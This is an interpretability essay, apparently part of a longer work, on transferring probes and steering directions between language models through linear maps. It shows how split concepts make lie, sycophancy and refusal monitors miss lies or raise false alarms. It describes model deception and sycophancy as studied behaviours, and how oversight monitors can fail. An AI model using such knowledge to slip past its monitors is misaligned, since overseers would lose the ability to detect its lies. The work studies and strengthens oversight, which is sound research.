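Correspondences relate features through the texts on which they fire. To reuse model A's probe or steering direction in model B, a team also needs a vector in B's activation space. Researchers get one by fitting a linear map between the two spaces, which doesn't require matching features first. Splits still cause problems, because if B divides a concept that A treats as one, the map mixes B's features in proportions that depend on the texts used to fit it.

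### Fitting a linear map

Both models read the same texts, and a program records each model's activations at one layer, usually on the last token. Ridge regression then finds the matrix $M_{A\to B}$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_x\|a_B(x)-M_{A\to B}\,a_A(x)-b\|^2+\eta\,\|M_{A\to B}\|^2 .$$

The second term keeps the matrix's entries small, and researchers choose its weight $\eta$ by testing the map on other texts. The texts need no labels. Researchers fit the reverse map, $M_{B\to A}$, separately, and it generally isn't the inverse of the forward map because each regression averages over whatever it can't predict.

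A common alternative is the orthogonal Procrustes map, which can rotate and reflect the space but can't stretch some directions more than others. Its reverse map is its transpose.

### Why the two kinds of direction move differently

A steering direction $v$ is a change in the activations. If A's activations move from $a_A$ to $a_A+v$, the mapped activations change by

$$\big(M_{A\to B}(a_A+v)+b\big)-\big(M_{A\to B}\,a_A+b\big)=M_{A\to B}\,v .$$

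The offset cancels, so the forward map carries the steering direction.

A probe $w$ instead turns activations into a score, $w\cdot a_A(x)$. In model B we have only $a_B(x)$, so we first have to estimate what A's activations would have been, using the reverse map and its offset $c$:

$$w\cdot a_A(x)\approx w\cdot\big(M_{B\to A}\,a_B(x)+c\big)=\big(M_{B\to A}^{\top}w\big)\cdot a_B(x)+w\cdot c .$$

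The probe for B is therefore $M_{B\to A}^{\top}w$, and the constant $w\cdot c$ only shifts the threshold. With a Procrustes map, both rules give the same vector.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) apply both rules to whole SAEs. They move each latent's encoder direction like a probe and its decoder direction like a steering direction.

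### What the map does at a split

We can work out the result for the untruth features in the 10,000 passages if we make some simplifying assumptions. We assume that every feature activation is 0 or 1, that only D (untruths) varies in A's activations, and that only L (lies), R (fiction) and P (polite untruths) vary in B's. We also assume that the directions of L, R and P in B have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that the ridge penalty is negligible.

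With a single yes-or-no input, regression maps D's direction to B's average activation when D fires minus B's average activation when D doesn't. R fires on 180 of D's 400 passages and on 70 of the other 9,600, so its weight is $180/400-70/9600$, or about 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.35 for L and 0.15 for P.

For the probe we need the reverse map, which predicts D from L, R and P. D fires on 140 of the 150 passages where L fires, and on 20 of the 9,500 passages where none of B's three features fires, so L's weight is $140/150-20/9500$, or 0.93.

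| Feature of model B | Weight in D's steering direction | Weight in D's probe |
|---|---|---|
| L (lies) | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| R (fiction) | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| P (polite untruths) | 0.15 | 0.60 |

These weights almost exactly equal the overlap shares from earlier, with recall for steering and precision for the probe. The steering direction pushes B more strongly towards whichever part covers most of D, which here is fiction. It pushes B about 1.27 units towards fiction for every unit towards lies. A team that subtracted it to make B lie less would suppress storytelling more than lying.

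In B, the probe instead scores lies highest, at about 0.93, compared with 0.72 for fiction and 0.60 for polite untruths. Its score in A was always 0 or 1, so any threshold in between gave the same result. In B, a threshold of 0.65 would miss polite untruths, and one of 0.8 would catch only lies. With a Procrustes map, both vectors would have weights of 0.60 on lies, 0.76 on fiction and 0.25 on polite untruths, so the probe would also score fiction highest.

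Moving a probe or steering direction from B to A loses the distinction between lies and fiction altogether. L's probe becomes 0.35 times D's direction, which gives every untruth in D the same score, so no threshold can separate the two. L's steering direction becomes 0.93 times D's, so it pushes A towards untruths in general.

AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, can hide this loss. L's carried probe reads only D, but its AUROC for recognising lies in the 10,000 passages is 0.95, because most passages contain no untruth and are easy to rule out. The probe keeps 91% of a perfect probe's above-chance performance, although 260 of the 400 passages on which D fires contain no lie by L's standard. To find the loss, researchers have to test whether the probe separates lies from fiction.

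### How other features change the result

Real activations contain thousands of features, and the map uses all of A's activations, including anything A's SAE failed to learn. Suppose A also has a storytelling feature, T, that fires on exactly the same passages as R. Regression then attributes fiction to T, so the map sends D's direction to 0.51 of L's plus 0.22 of P's, with none of R's, and the carried steering direction no longer pushes towards fiction.

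L's probe also recovers. When moved into A, it becomes 0.51 times D's direction minus 0.37 times T's, so it scores 0.51 on untruths outside fiction and 0.14 on untruths within fiction. A may therefore hold a distinction that no latent for D shows, and a linear map can use that distinction.

Extra features in B can make the carried steering direction worse. Suppose B has a feature for quotation marks that fires on half of D's passages and 10% of the others. If nothing in A accounts for quotation marks, the carried direction includes that feature with a weight of 0.40, more than it gives to lies. The regression can't separate the features in B that make up D from those that merely occur alongside it.

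The general conclusion depends less on the other assumptions. If activations vary in strength, texts where a feature fires strongly count for more. If the directions for lies and fiction are similar in B, steering towards one also steers towards the other, and a probe for one partly responds to the other.

### Probes keep more of their performance than steering directions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probe transfer and steering transfer on the same three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted a ridge map from each model to each of the other two, using 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia. They then used these six maps to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment, which gave 12 cases.

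The steering direction was the mean difference, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. The probe started from the same difference but gave less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot among texts of the same class. To compare steering directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker measured each one's effect at the strength that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by a fixed amount.

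Probes moved from one model to another kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Moved steering directions had 44–93% of the effect of the target's own, and kept less than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. Criteria fixed in advance counted 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak. Only three cases fitted a category under these criteria. The models strongly shared both the probe and the steering direction in two of them, and strongly shared the probe but only weakly shared the steering direction in the third. The other nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering figure fell between 50% and 80%.

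The comparison has other weaknesses, which Sadeghi and Becker discuss. AUROC changes little near its maximum, so a probe can lose some of its ability to separate the classes and still score well. When they measured that separation directly, carried probes kept 65–79% of it and did better than steering in only nine cases. The maps also explained just 13–47% of the variance on the truthfulness and sentiment texts, compared with 48–70% on neutral text, so they may have caused some of the steering loss. The 12 cases also aren't independent, because they come from three models. I think the result is a plausible tendency that needs testing on more models.

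The evidence for using separate rules to move probes and steering directions is stronger. When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into Gemma with the steering rule, the probes kept at most 17% of their above-chance performance, compared with 86–91% with the probe rule. Steering directions did worse in all 12 cases when moved with the probe rule instead of the steering rule.

Even within one model, a good probe can be a poor steering direction. For truthfulness, a nearly optimal probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. Gemma's mean difference still steered the model, though it was barely better than chance as a probe.

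### Features that carry over within a model family

Chen and colleagues used pairs of different-sized models from the same family, such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained the forward and reverse maps together, with a penalty when either map failed to undo the other.

When an SAE was carried from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one, the variance it left unexplained rose from 21% to 42%, partly because its directions can span no more dimensions than the smaller model has. Starting from a carried SAE still reduced the computation needed to train an SAE to high accuracy on the larger Pythia model by 30–50%. Like a frozen shared dictionary, a carried SAE keeps the old model's divisions between concepts.

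To find out which features carry over, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a latent structural if it fired on every version, as one for the last comma in a list would, and semantic if it fired on only some. They then correlated each latent's estimated contribution to the next word in one model with its estimated contribution in the other.

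Structural latents carried over fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to carry over either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. That would produce splits in which a small model has D and a large one has L, R and P, but they didn't test for splits directly.

A few latents with known functions kept those functions. For example, two latents that affect how certain the model is about the next word kept the properties associated with that role.

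Steering the language of the reply also gave mixed results. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B answered in the intended language.

| Language | Its own steering direction | Direction carried from Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Directions for languages common in web text tended to carry over better. For French, the carried direction did far better than the target model's own, so the target's own direction isn't always a good standard. Directions for following formatting instructions carried over less well, perhaps because the maps weren't trained on the special tokens that mark chat turns.

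### The map's training texts

A map between models can carry a direction only if the map's training texts vary along that direction. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this on 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. One of the directions they carried makes a model refuse requests. They measured how many more harmless requests the target model refused with the carried direction, as a percentage of the increase caused by the target's own refusal direction.

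A map trained on ordinary questions recovered 54% of the effect. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the training data raised this to 102%. A map trained only on school mathematics problems recovered 2%. Random directions recovered at most 1%, so the effect was specific to the direction used.

Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a coverage score. Let $\delta$ be the source direction, written as a row, and let $X$ contain A's centred activations on the map's training texts, one text per row. The score is

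$$c=\frac{\|\delta S\|}{\|\delta\|},\qquad S=(X^{\top}X+\eta I)^{-1}X^{\top}X .$$

It is close to 1 if the texts vary strongly along $\delta$ and 0 if they don't vary along it at all. If the two models' activations are linearly related, apart from random noise, the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the direction and the pair of models. For refusal, the extra prompts raised $c$ from 0.88 to 0.995, which lowers the limit from $0.47\kappa$ to $0.10\kappa$. In the experiments, refusal recovery averaged 99% when $c$ was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8.

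Good coverage doesn't rule out a split, since the score uses only A's activations. Comparing the carried direction with the target's own direction may not reveal a split either. If a team builds a mean difference in B from the passages where D does and doesn't fire, it gets the same weights as the carried direction: 0.35, 0.44 and 0.15. The transfer would look perfect, but the vector would still steer mostly towards fiction. To detect this, the team has to measure the effects on lies, fiction and polite untruths separately.

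The choice of texts can also change the vector's direction, even if neither model changes. Adding 200 passages on which both D and L fire would change the weights to 0.57 for L, 0.29 for R and 0.10 for P. The carried direction would then push mostly towards lies.

### Poor transfers and fragile successes

A map can fit activations better overall and still transfer probes worse. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between six models from four families. Ridge regression and small neural networks predicted activations more accurately than Procrustes maps, but the probes they transferred worked worse. These more flexible maps shrank directions that vary little in ordinary text, and the probes depended on some of those directions. Sadeghi and Becker, however, found that Procrustes maps transferred probes about as well as ridge maps in 10 of 12 cases.

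With Procrustes maps, the probes kept 94–99.5% of their above-chance AUROC on three tasks where the label depends only on the input, such as recognising unsafe requests. On sycophancy, where the label depends on whether the model changes its answer to please the user, the AUROC of one type of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because the two models often changed their answers on different questions. Even a perfectly transferred probe for A's sycophancy would therefore detect B's poorly. Deception probes could have the same problem if they are meant to detect the model's own lies rather than lies in a text it reads.

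Other results on truth and deception are less encouraging:

- *Rift* (2026) trained deception probes that worked across model families, but the result became fragile once honest and deceptive prompts had the same length. Some of the apparent transfer may come from prompt structure.
- *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scored attention heads, which are components within a layer, by how well they track whether an answer is faithful to the supplied context. Between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, scores from carried probes correlated at only 0.31 with the native scores, up from 0.10 without a Procrustes map.
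- Armstrong and colleagues cite work by Syed (2026) in which a carried direction for misaligned behaviour changed other models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute some earlier failures to poor coverage in the training texts. In their tests, a map fitted on texts about one subject explained 48% of the variance on new texts about that subject, but on other subjects it did much worse than predicting the average. Poor coverage probably doesn't explain every failure, though. When Kim and colleagues screened models for their shared activation space, they found that a linear map worked very well for some models and almost not at all for others.

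Even with 1.7 million positions in web text, the linear (ridge) maps in *SharedSAE* explained only 61% of the variance in another model's activations, compared with 73% for translation through the shared dictionary. *SharedSAE* also tried predicting each latent's activation in one model from many latents in the other, which should help if the models split concepts differently. This never beat using the same latent in both models. That result is some evidence against widespread splits among the shared latents, but training had pushed those latents to match.

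Success can be misleading if researchers train the map on the task. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that a map trained to make two joined models perform well can rely on cues that neither model used. The map may then be solving part of the task. Fitting the map to match activations on unlabelled text, as most of the studies above do, reduces this risk.

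### When mismatched layers look like a split

Two models may form the same features at different depths. Suppose A has only D at layer 10 but separates lies, fiction and polite untruths by layer 14, while B separates them by layer 12. If researchers compare A's layer 10 with B's layer 12, B will seem to split a concept that A lumps together. The difference disappears if they compare B's layer 12 with A's layer 14 instead.

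Most of the studies above compare layers at about the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model, which can miss a feature. In the refusal experiments, Qwen2.5-72B's own refusal direction had no effect a quarter or half of the way through the model, but three quarters of the way through, it made the model refuse every harmless request.

No single layer may be right if A represents lies clearly at one layer and fiction at another. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) therefore proposes predicting each layer of the target from all the source's layers, with a separate matrix for each, but it leaves the training to others because of the cost. For a probe, the reverse map then has a matrix $M_i$ for each layer $i$ of B, and the score becomes

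$$w\cdot\sum_i M_i\,a_B^{(i)}(x)=\sum_i\big(M_i^{\top}w\big)\cdot a_B^{(i)}(x),$$

leaving out the constant. A probe on one layer of A becomes a set of directions, one for each layer of B. Steering is more complicated because a push at one layer also changes the later ones, so the map has to carry all those changes.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a less compute-intensive version on 42 ordered pairs of models. For each text, their method calculates how much each source layer contributes to each target layer, then converts the mixture with a network shared by all layers. Target layers typically drew on a band of neighbouring source layers, and deeper target layers drew on deeper bands.

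The table compares this method with one that uses the same kind of network but pairs layers by relative depth. The middle columns show how often a mapped activation was closest to the target model's activation for the same text. The last two columns show the AUROC of probes moved between models for detecting wrong answers to trivia questions.

| Map's direction | Right text, relative depth | Right text, many layers | Probe, relative depth | Probe, many layers |
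|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between similar sizes | 73% | 83% | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Larger to smaller | 76% | 85% | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Smaller to larger | 69% | 81% | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The many-layer map clearly matches texts better, but it improves the probes only a little. Sudakov and colleagues also found that keeping only the most important source layer for each target layer hurt performance. This is weaker evidence that features are spread over several layers, because removing most of the inputs from a map trained to use them would probably hurt it anyway. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, since each layer adds to the output of the one before, so a map can use several layers even if a single layer contains the feature.

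Versions that used the same layer weights for every text did worse, so the best match between layers may depend on the text. If so, a layer mismatch could make a concept look split on some texts but not on others.

Researchers can check for a layer mismatch by training a probe at each layer of A to tell lies from fiction, which doesn't require a map between the models. If the probe works at layer 14 but not at layer 10, they should compare the models again using layer 14 before recording a split. If it also works at layer 10, A represents the distinction there but its dictionary doesn't capture it. If the probe fails at every layer, A probably doesn't represent the distinction linearly, and no linear map can supply it.

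## Errors that reach oversight

Teams that move a probe or a labelled latent to a new model often want it for oversight, for example to flag passages where the model may be lying. A wrong correspondence can then lead to missed lies, false alarms or mistaken beliefs about what the model represents. The type of error depends mostly on how the two models' concepts relate, so a team can often predict it from the match.

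### Sorting the errors by cause

Of the 10,000 passages, we treat the 150 on which L fires as the lies the team wants to catch. The table shows how a monitor performs after different moves. Precision is the share of flagged passages that contain a lie.

| Error | Move | Passages flagged | Lies caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No part left out | D to the union of L, R and P | 500 | 150 | 0.30 |
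| A split matched to one part | D to R | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| A merge used as a fine feature | L to D | 400 | 140 | 0.35 |
| A feature declared absent | D to nothing | 0 | 0 | – |
| Errors that add up over a chain | L to D to R | 250 | 0 | 0 |

R, the fiction feature, is D's best single match by F, so a method that gives each feature one partner could easily choose it. A monitor built on R catches no lies, but it might pass a casual check because D also flags 72% of the passages that R flags. The union of L, R and P catches every lie but also raises 350 false alarms.

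The opposite move, from L to D, keeps most of the lies, but it also adds many false alarms, most of them fiction.

A wrong label can mislead people without changing when a monitor fires. If D has the label "lies", which is too narrow, a team would count 400 lies instead of 150. If L has the label "untruths", which is too broad, the team would report untruths in 1.5% of passages, although D fires on them in 4%. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* gives a real example from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. An automatic labelling program labelled one latent "OpenAI", but steering with it made the model identify itself as ChatGPT. Someone looking for the model's beliefs about its own identity could easily skip a latent with that label.

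A feature can also seem absent when it isn't, as D does in model B with a similarity cut-off of 0.7. Absorption can have a similar effect. Suppose 60 of the 150 lies are false claims about prices, and a latent for prices fires on them instead of L. L then misses 40% of the lies. A researcher who tested L only on false price claims would see it never fire and might conclude that B doesn't treat them as lies. Crosscoder training can also make a shared latent look exclusive to one model.

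Errors can add up when a team moves a monitor from each model to its successor. Suppose A replaces B, and then C, which divides untruths exactly as B does, replaces A. L's best match in A is D, and D's best single match in C is the fiction feature, so after two moves a monitor for lies has become a monitor for fiction. Even if each move keeps 90% of the lies that the previous monitor caught, only 59% remain after five moves. There seem to be no published experiments on such chains. Testing every new monitor on the original labelled lies, instead of comparing it with the previous monitor, would at least show the accumulated loss.

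### When the texts change

The number of false alarms from a merged feature depends on what people use the model for. Suppose a team uses D to find lies, and the model becomes popular with novelists. As a result, the number of fiction passages on which D fires rises from 180 to 1,800. D now flags 2,020 passages, of which 140 contain lies, so its precision falls from 0.35 to about 0.07. Reviewers now read about 14 flagged passages for each lie they find, up from about three.

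Some common measures barely show the problem. D still catches 93% of the lies, and its AUROC for lies falls only from 0.95 to 0.88. Raising the threshold helps only if D fires more strongly on lies than on fiction. The added passages wouldn't affect a monitor based on L, because L doesn't fire on any of them.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The untruth features are an invented example, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 have found several safety concepts that language models split even though people use one label for them.

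Harm is one example. Researchers have often used the direction that makes a model refuse as a detector of harmful requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether harmfulness and refusal coincide. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. The informative cases were harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

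Harmful instructions that the model accepted tended to resemble other harmful ones at the end of the instruction, but other accepted ones at the end of the prompt. A monitor that reads refusal would therefore tend to miss harmful requests that the model is about to carry out, which matter most.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a causal test. After a harmless instruction, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't, because that direction promotes words of refusal, including "No", as the researchers explained in the comments on their LessWrong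 post of the same title. They add in the post that harmfulness directions may vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent, so "harmful" may itself need splitting.

Models differ in how sharply they separate harmfulness from refusal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each from five model families, using activations from both the prompt and the response. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two response directions in two of the models.

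| Model | Layer 12 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At the later layer, layer 27, a refusal monitor for Qwen would pick up much more harmfulness than one for Llama. That layer is almost the last in Qwen but not in Llama, so depth could explain part of the gap, although Chua and colleagues report a similar structure a few layers earlier in Qwen. In all five families, they found a layer where the two response directions were fairly separate. But they chose these layers with a score that rewards separation, so the result doesn't show that the models separate the two directions at most layers.

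### Kinds of lie

Deception detection is the closest real parallel to D, L, R and P. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-9B using pairs of system prompts, one asking for honesty and the other for a particular kind of deception, such as a white lie, a bluff or concealment. They covered 16 kinds of deception and tested the probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers.

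| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic prompt about a deceptive person | 0.689 on average |
| One probe chosen for all ten collections | 0.721 on average |
| Best of the 16 specific probes for each collection | 0.797 on average |
| Trained on labelled answers from the collection | at least 0.993 on nine of ten |

The third figure is probably a little high, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing the results. But some of the advantage is real. The probe that did best on half of a collection also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. On artificial test sets made for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases.

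The 16 probes fell into four groups, and scores within each group tended to rise and fall together. White lies and exaggeration were in one group, and overt lies and concealment were in another. The generic probe flagged a lot of harmless fiction, a problem D also has. When the model played a company spokesperson and gave a truthful answer that was bad for the company, the generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies correctly classified it as honest.

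These groups show which probes behave alike, but that doesn't necessarily mean Gemma has four separate features. Natarajan and colleagues grouped the probes for only one model, so their work doesn't show whether other models divide deception the same way.

Lies that a model tells on instruction may also differ from lies it tells unprompted. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B, treating fabrications and omissions separately. The directions for instructed and spontaneous lies had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions. Unrelated directions would have a similarity of about 0.01, so the directions for the two kinds of lie overlap but are far from identical.

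Luikham then trained probes to sort answers into fabrications, omissions and honest answers. The table shows how many of each the probes classified correctly in the other setting.

| Training lies | Test lies | Fabrications | Omissions | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 16% | 39% | 99.5% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 100% | 92% | 94% |

A simpler probe that only separated honest from deceptive answers did much better. Trained on instructed lies, it reached a balanced accuracy of 89% on spontaneous ones, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. Probes trained on instructed lies could therefore usually recognise a spontaneous lie but not its kind. Probes trained on spontaneous lies could also distinguish the kinds of instructed lie. This matters for oversight because most training data consists of instructed lies. Luikham didn't test whether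 other models show the same pattern.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also found that the kind of lie affects how easily probes detect it. The order of difficulty among fabrication, exaggeration and omission varied across datasets and layers, and training probes on a mixture of the three didn't necessarily help.

The evidence that models differ is better for sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements, including definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. In the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others, but its AUROC on sycophantic lies was only about 0.55.

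They then compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of a 70B and an 8B Llama model, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar drop. Chat training had apparently moved sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods, so even two versions of one model can divide untruths differently. A truth monitor moved from a base model to its chat version could lose much of its limited ability to catch these lies.

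A probe trained on all the kinds together performed close to the best specialised probe on each kind. So the chat model has a direction that covers them all, but training a probe on only one kind doesn't find it.

### Kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy also divides into distinct behaviors. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied three behaviors: sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a user's false claim; genuine agreement, where the claim is true; and exaggerated praise of the user. They used arithmetic and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when no user had stated an opinion, so a wrong answer was unlikely to come from ignorance.

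In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 to both throughout. A monitor on an early layer would therefore merge two kinds of agreement that are separate in a later layer.

Steering showed that the model can also use the directions separately. The table gives average changes across layers, in percentage points.

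| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The geometry was similar in five models from three families, so models seem to divide these behaviours in broadly the same way. The size of the steering effects varied a lot, however. The behaviours were less cleanly separated on harder questions about common misconceptions, but steering still mostly changed the intended behaviour.

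*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) shows what can happen when a team uses a merged direction as if it captured a single narrow concept. Its steering direction, derived from casually worded prompts, captured agreement in general. With casual wording, the model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time, and steering against the direction reduced correct agreement on hard facts by only 3%. With neutral wording, it agreed sycophantically only 5% of the time, but the same steering reduced correct agreement by 30%. A team that tested only casual prompts would have missed most of the loss in correct agreement.

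### Training a new probe instead

A team can avoid many of these errors by training a new probe on the new model instead of matching features, and this is usually the better choice when good labels are available. Natarajan and colleagues' probes did far better with labelled answers from each collection than with even the best-matched prompt. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes another case from Liars' Bench, a set of 72,863 honest and dishonest answers from four models. Two general probes failed on the part built from questions about hazardous knowledge, and only the probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, probes carried over from another model also performed less well than probes trained on the target model.

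Retraining a probe takes little work when the label depends only on the text. If people have already marked 1,000 requests as safe or unsafe, the team can run the new model on the same requests and fit a probe to its activations, without matching features between the models.

Labeling is harder when the label depends on what the model does. A false answer from model A can't serve as an example of model B lying, so the team has to get B to lie and then confirm that it did. Spontaneous lies can be rare, and Luikham got so few spontaneous fabrications that the steering experiment needed an extra test. Luikham also dropped a third kind of deception, distortion, because it was too hard to elicit. A language model assigned the labels and agreed with human ratings on 85% of fabrications and 82% of omissions. A team can instead ask the model to lie, but in Luikham's experiments, probes trained on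 instructed lies did worse on spontaneous ones, especially at distinguishing the kinds of deception.

With few labels, training may also find the wrong direction. *The Geometry of Lies* points out that when there are fewer examples than dimensions, many directions fit the training data. If every labelled lie came from a sales conversation, for instance, a probe for sales talk would fit perfectly. Natarajan and colleagues got their near-perfect scores by testing probes on the same collections that supplied the training answers, so the scores don't show that the probes would detect lies in new situations.

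A team without labels could use the old model to produce them, by running both models on the same texts and training a probe in B to predict when D fires in A. This avoids human labelling but copies D's boundaries. Under the simplifying assumptions of the earlier transfer example, least-squares training gives the same probe as transferring D's probe through the linear map, so the new probe would still flag novelists.

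An imperfect match can still reduce the work of labelling. Lies make up 1.5% of the 10,000 passages, so people would have to read about 6,700 random passages to find 100 lies. Of the passages on which D fires, 35% are lies, so people would need to read only about 290 of those. The team would then train a new probe on the labelled passages. The training set should also include some randomly chosen passages, because D misses 10 of the 150 lies, and a probe trained only on D's selections might never learn to recognise the kind D misses.

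Retraining alone doesn't solve the problem of splits, either. A probe trained on examples labelled "deception" covers only the kinds of deception in those examples, as the failure on sycophantic lies in Ying and colleagues' work shows. The team still has to work out which kinds there are.

### SAE latents compared with ordinary probes

When labels are available, there is little evidence that a probe built from SAE latents beats an ordinary one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) summarises a comparison by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, who tested both kinds of probe for detecting deception in Llama 3.3 70B. Logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, was best at telling deceptive answers from unrelated conversations, but the methods performed about equally at telling deceptive answers from honest ones.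 For steering, Vennemeyer and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, in which the difference between average activations did better than SAEs.

Absorption is one reason to expect this, because an ordinary probe can still use any information about the absorbed cases that remains in the activations. But the comparisons were within one model, so they don't show which kind of probe transfers better between models.

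The main advantage of latents is that researchers can find them without knowing what to look for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses requests on copyright grounds. The researchers hadn't known about this mechanism, so they wouldn't have had labels for it. Most of the latents the method assigned to one model didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and the paper recommends screening with the method and then running other tests. If screening finds something important, a team can collect examples of it and train an ordinary probe.

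### Checks before use

When a monitor is moved from one model to another, the team should measure its recall separately on held-out lies, fiction and polite untruths, because an average can hide a missing part. For example, a monitor made from R and P fires on 60% of D's passages but catches no lies. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of lies, the team needs to test it on 59 independent held-out lies with no misses. Testing all three parts this way would take about 180 examples.

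The test should also include harmless cases that resemble the target. For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio used genuine agreement, which made up 29% of their negative examples. A probe that had only learned to detect agreement would misclassify these. For lies, suitable cases include fiction, honest mistakes and truthful answers from someone under pressure to lie. Some test cases should come from settings the training data didn't cover. If the training lies were instructed, for example, the test could include spontaneous ones. The team should set the threshold on texts from the place where the monitor will run, since the mix of texts determines how many false alarms reviewers get.

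Causal tests can show whether a label is too broad. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Qwen's latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party might have represented propaganda in general, so the researchers also used it to steer the model on prompts about other countries. The model began writing about the Chinese Communist Party anyway, which supports the narrower label.

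These tests need a comparison with random directions, because without one the effect of steering can look larger than it is. When Luikham steered Llama away from spontaneous fabrication, the instructed direction made 97% of the fabricated answers honest, and the spontaneous direction made 86% honest. Random directions of the same strength also made 35% honest.

A direction can fail a causal test and still be a good monitor. In Ying and colleagues' experiments on Llama-8B, directions specific to one kind of truth slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers, while a direction that detected truth across all kinds slightly weakened it. Luikham found that the last token of the prompt gave the best steering directions, although a probe at that position could barely detect spontaneous lies. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression detected deception better and the difference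 in averages steered better, but the reverse was true for sycophancy. A failed steering test is a good reason not to steer with a direction, but results on held-out cases matter more when judging it as a monitor.

The same-model control shows how much of the error comes from the dictionaries. Suppose a lie monitor misses 20% of lies after being moved from A to B. If it misses 15% after being moved between two of B's dictionaries, most of the loss may have nothing to do with differences between A and B, and an ordinary probe would probably help more than better feature matching.

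*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* repeated its search with three seeds, which is a related check. It found the broad latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in all three runs, but the narrower political latents and the American exceptionalism latent in only two. A team that ran the search once could therefore have missed one of these by chance and declared it absent. The repeats still compare two different models, and no published study of oversight monitors seems to include the same-model control.
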